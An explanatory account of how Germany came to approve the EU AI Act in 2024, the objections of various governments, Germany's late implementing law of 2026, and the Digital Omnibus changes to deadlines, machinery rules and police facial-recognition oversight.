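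Even a short renegotiation could have used up the time left to pass the law before the European elections. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the justice ministry had told the digital committee in December that the European Parliament's last chance to vote was, as far as he remembered, in early April. If it missed that date, the law would have to wait for the next Parliament. By early February the plenary vote was provisionally planned for 10 and 11 April, less than ten weeks away, and lawyers still had to polish a text of several hundred pages. AlgorithmWatch also expected the schedule to fail if the ambassadors did not approve the text.

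Hacker quoted an old Brussels saying that anyone who wants a law passed later doesn't want it passed at all. He suspected that a postponement could be a hidden attempt to stop the Act. Ommer doubted that governments were stalling. He argued that if they had wanted to delay the Act until after the elections, they could have adjourned in December instead of struggling to reach a deal. This suggests that governments did not plan from the beginning to kill the Act, though one could have changed its mind after reading the text.

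Hacker pointed out that high-risk systems already on the market would be exempt from the Act unless their makers changed them significantly. If the rules had started a year later, another year's worth of recruitment tools and credit scoring systems could have been exempt, a further drawback of delay that got little attention.

The Belgian presidency continued to refuse to reopen the text, leaving governments with what Bertuzzi called a "take-it-or-leave-it" choice. It also kept to a tight timetable, partly to leave time for the lawyers and partly to limit last-minute lobbying. This was sensible for a presidency that wanted the law, but a government with a narrow, justified complaint could not get it fixed before the vote and could only threaten to withhold its approval.

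That threat might have worked if four states had made it together. Belgium would then have had to choose between losing the Act and reopening negotiations with the Parliament. But the Parliament had united behind binding rules for powerful models, and it had already made concessions on police use of facial recognition. If the governments had asked for lighter rules on models, the Parliament's negotiators could have asked for stricter limits on the police in return. Svenja Hahn would have welcomed such limits, but France, whose vote the opponents needed, had insisted on keeping facial recognition available to the police.

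## How Berlin came to approve the text and what became of the objections

### From the Chancellery's intervention to the ambassadors' vote

When Table.Media reported on 29 January that the Chancellery had intervened, the coalition had four days left to agree. Press reports from that week do not explain what Scholz's officials proposed, but by the next day the dispute was over. *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, 2024), a Reuters report, cited four sources as saying that the FDP had dropped its objections. Wissing then announced that the wrangling over the German position had ended "with an acceptable compromise". The lead ministries, economics and justice, confirmed that Germany would vote yes.

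Bertuzzi wrote that Wissing was isolated from his coalition partners and had to give up his reservations, which is closer to a defeat than to a compromise in which both sides move. Table.Media also wrote that Wissing had wanted a different AI Act but could not get his way.

His decision also settled the matter in Brussels, because the other doubtful governments could hardly form a blocking minority without Germany. Italy gave in with little resistance. It had no leading AI start-up to defend, and it wanted to avoid a public dispute while it held that year's G7 presidency, with AI high on the agenda.

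France held out longest, although its government was also divided. The economics ministry disliked the deal, the culture ministry wanted protection for rightsholders, and the interior ministry was satisfied with the exceptions for the police. France agreed "with strict conditions", all of which concerned how the Commission and the member states would apply the Act. It wanted them to protect trade secrets, avoid burdening companies with excessive obligations for high-risk systems, and reassess the threshold for models with systemic risk.

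Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* credits France with two gains: regular updates of that threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, part of the law's explanatory preamble. The French economics ministry said it had been heard. But a source told the agency that the definition of models with systemic risk had not changed, and the Commission already had the power to adjust the threshold.

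On 2 February the ambassadors approved the text unanimously. Austria voted yes despite serious complaints, which it set out in a statement for the minutes, *AT Protokollerklärung* (2024). It considered the exceptions for live facial recognition too broad and thought the Act should in principle also have banned later identification from recordings. It also questioned whether a law about markets was the right place to regulate the police. The Austrian government, rather than the German one, thus put on the official record an objection close to Svenja Hahn's complaint about facial recognition.

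The two German lead ministers, Habeck and Buschmann, commented on the vote in a joint press release published by the economics ministry (BMWK). Habeck, of the Greens, said that the balancing act between AI's potential and its risks had succeeded. He promised to apply the rules with legal certainty for companies, lean structures and little red tape. Buschmann called it a good day for fundamental rights as well as for innovation, and said the government would have to keep checking whether the balance was still right. Habeck sounded more like Wissing than Buschmann did. The release does not quote Wissing.

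### What Wissing obtained

Wissing said he had won improvements for small and medium-sized companies that would spare them disproportionate requirements. He gave no details, and any such improvement from January is hard to find. The negotiators had finalised the operative articles in December, and Agence Europe's source spoke of few last-minute changes. The ministries' press release lists benefits for small firms, above all the regulatory sandboxes that the German government had proposed. But Franziska Brantner had already welcomed those on 13 December, so if Wissing meant these provisions, they predate the dispute.

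Germany had put its objections on record when it voted for the Council's draft in December 2022, but this time it did not record those that remained. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2024) lists statements on the AI Act by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission. Germany had attached a statement to a different law, a regulation on substances of human origin such as blood and tissue, only three days earlier. A statement on the AI Act would have required the three parties to agree on yet another text, which may be why they did not make one. When ministers formally adopted the Act in May, the accompanying statements again came from other governments, France and Austria.

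The European Commission's *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024), submitted for the ambassadors' vote, is the closest thing to a written concession. In it, the Commission promised to set up a group of experts from national authorities as soon as the Act was adopted. The group would help it write guidance to avoid duplicate procedures for products already covered by other EU rules, including medical devices, diagnostic tests and machinery. The group would also clarify the term "safety component", which helps determine whether the AI in a machine counts as high-risk. The term clearly covers software that stops a robot arm when a hand comes too close, but it is less clear whether it covers software that monitors the arm for wear.

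This was the FDP's complaint about double regulation, and Germany helped get it addressed. Table.Media reported that Germany and France had asked the Commission to deal with practical problems of this kind. According to the meeting minutes described in Kroet (2024), *Commission sets up expert group for AI trade secrets, copyright questions*, the German representative supported the expert group, said that the link between the AI Act and other laws needed clarifying, and had questions about law enforcement and border control.

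None of the reports from 30 January mentions the Commission's statement, so it is unclear whether Wissing knew about it when he gave way. The statement was a modest gain. Guidance can show a company how to satisfy two laws with one set of documents, but the company must still comply with both. The statement contains nothing specific about small firms. On general-purpose AI models, the Commission promised a template and detailed guidance for the summary of training data, and said it would keep the models' rapid development in mind when it updated the criteria, but neither promise removed a duty. The Commission also confirmed that member states could pass stricter laws on facial recognition, which the Act already allowed.

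Wissing also promised that Germany would use "the maximum scope" to avoid double regulation when it applied the Act. But an EU regulation applies directly, and a national government cannot soften its requirements. Germany could choose the supervising authorities, organise help for companies and set rules on fines, but it could not exempt a maker of medical software from one of the two laws.

### Germany names its authorities a year late

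After the Act entered into force in August 2024, Wissing told the German Press Agency that he would have preferred a more innovation-friendly law. "But in the end, a compromise is better than no regulation at all," Aussiedlerbote quotes him as saying. Before the final trilogue, he had sounded more relaxed about a possible failure, so he had either changed his mind or decided that the result was not so bad. He now wanted lean supervision by authorities that companies already knew.

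The coalition collapsed in November 2024, before Germany had named the authorities that would supervise the Act, and the country missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for doing so. Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* attributes the delay to the government's early end. The digital ministry of the next government, formed by the CDU/CSU and the SPD, had a draft ready in September 2025, and the cabinet approved the bill in February 2026. Because of the delay, companies were already subject to the Act's rules on models and bans on certain uses while Germany had not settled who would supervise most of it.

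The new digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, defended the bill with arguments that Wissing could have used. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, Wildberger (2026) promised the Bundestag no expensive gold-plating and no new "KI-Superbehörde" (AI super-authority). Companies would keep their existing supervisors, so an authority that already checks lifts or toys, for example, would also check the AI in them. The Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks, would handle everything the law did not assign elsewhere and would advise the other authorities.

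The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, thought this would produce the duplication that the government wanted to avoid. In an opinion of March 2026, which the Bundesregierung (2026) published with its reply, the states complained that they and the federation would both have to build up the same expertise. They asked for more responsibilities to go to the Bundesnetzagentur. In one of their examples, the financial regulator BaFin would supervise a bank's software for credit checks, but the Bundesnetzagentur would supervise AI that the same bank used for purposes not directly connected with its financial business.

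A lift manufacturer probably prefers one familiar inspector for the whole product, while a company that sells AI to many industries would rather deal with one AI authority than with a dozen product authorities. The government chose the first arrangement, and the final law keeps the split for banks.

The parties' roles had also changed since 2024. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the CDU/CSU and SPD supported the bill in the digital committee, the Greens and the AfD opposed it, and the Left abstained. The FDP no longer had seats in the Bundestag. The committee added a duty to evaluate the new structure after 18 months and again after three years, when the government must ask companies whether they find it practical and innovation-friendly.

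The Bundestag passed the law implementing the AI Act on 11 June 2026. In *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), published the same day, Susanne Dehmel of the industry association Bitkom welcomed the additional certainty for companies. In February 2024 she had doubted that the Act would bring much legal certainty. The Bundesrat (2026) let the law pass on 10 July, and Germany published it on 28 July, almost a year after the deadline.

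### The Digital Omnibus on AI

By then the EU had changed the Act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, as part of a wider effort to simplify EU law. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, the Parliament approved it on 16 June, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before the Act's main rules for high-risk systems would have begun to apply.

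The haste had to do with the deadlines, which the omnibus moves back. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. BDI, the federation of German industry, welcomed the delay because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were unfinished. Hacker had warned in January 2024 that there was little time to prepare them.

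The delay gives small firms time, but it does not lower the cost of compliance once the rules apply. It also postpones the protection the SPD wanted for job applicants and borrowers. By Hacker's reasoning about systems already on the market, the delay may leave some systems permanently outside the Act, since companies have 16 more months to sell recruitment tools before the rules begin.

The clearest change on double regulation concerned machinery. The AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to products under the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines. Instead, the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. A manufacturer of industrial robots will therefore follow one law instead of two. Its obligations under that law will depend on requirements the Commission still has to write, so the relief is mainly procedural.

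The machinery change went further than the guidance promised in February 2024. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, describes it in *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late proposal that long remained contentious. Industry had pushed hard for it, and DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a European association of technology companies, had led a joint letter from more than 50 associations shortly before the deal.

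Other sectors got less relief. According to the Council of the European Union, the omnibus lets the Commission limit the AI Act's application to medical devices, toys, lifts, watercraft and some other products where a sector law already has similar AI requirements. The Commission would do so through an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. Makers of medical software, Hacker's main example of double regulation, will have to wait to see whether the Commission uses this power. The omnibus also requires the Commission to publish guidance on how companies under sector laws can comply with as little burden as possible. This resembles the promise of February 2024 but is legally binding.

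The German government had presented regulatory sandboxes as one of the Act's main benefits for start-ups, but national authorities have until 2 August 2027 to set them up. German law already provides for one at the Bundesnetzagentur, though start-ups elsewhere may have to wait longer.

In a letter to the Bundesrat in April 2026, the Bundesregierung (2026) reported that it had pressed to go further, by ending double regulation in heavily regulated industries and having checks done under each sector's existing procedures. It also wanted the Commission to clarify that simple statistical methods such as linear regression do not count as AI. This would answer part of an old complaint about the Act's definition of AI. The German AI Association had criticised the definition in January 2024, and Slovakia's statement on the ambassadors' vote had asked the Commission to clarify it (Slovak Republic,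 2024). The letter came from Thomas Jarzombek, who had attacked the December deal as an opposition deputy and was now a state secretary in the digital ministry.

One German demand would have weakened the Act's protection of fundamental rights. The Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess how their use affects those rights. The government had wanted to abolish this separate assessment since October 2025 because it considered the assessment under data protection law sufficient. The SPD, which had defended the Act in 2024 for the sake of fundamental rights, was also a partner in this government. The Council's summary of the main changes does not list the abolition of the assessment.

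In May, government sources told Table.Media that Germany had hoped for more improvements but would approve the outcome.

### What the omnibus leaves untouched

Wissing objected in principle that the Act regulates a technology and not only its uses. The omnibus does little to change that. The duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the Council's summary mentions no relief from them. In this area, the omnibus mainly clarifies when the Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises a system whose provider also developed the underlying model. Germany had asked for exceptions for its security authorities and got them, so law enforcement and border management stay under national supervision.

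Lawmakers made the Act stricter in one respect, by adding a ban on AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent or depictions of child sexual abuse. Because this ban targets a particular use, it fits Wissing's preference for regulating applications better than most of what he had objected to.

Hahn's objection has fared worst. The omnibus did not settle who must authorise a search of recorded footage, and the German government did not use its freedom to set stricter limits when it wrote the implementing law. Section 1 of the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) confines the law to supervising authorities, support for innovation and fines. Any German limit beyond those in the Act would have to come from another law, such as a police law or the code of criminal procedure.

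The implementing law creates an independent chamber to supervise AI in sensitive areas, including law enforcement and border control. Its members are the president and two vice-presidents of the Bundesnetzagentur. The Bundesrat had doubted whether this arrangement was compatible with EU law, which it read as reserving the task for data protection authorities or bodies with similar guarantees of independence. State authorities supervise the AI that state police use.

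The chamber also cannot review the point that worried Hahn. Under section 4, it may not review whether the police met the AI Act's conditions for ordering facial recognition or for using it in an individual case, whether for live identification or for searches of recordings. It can examine whether the software meets the Act's technical requirements, but not whether federal police officers had the necessary authorisation to run a suspect's picture through it.
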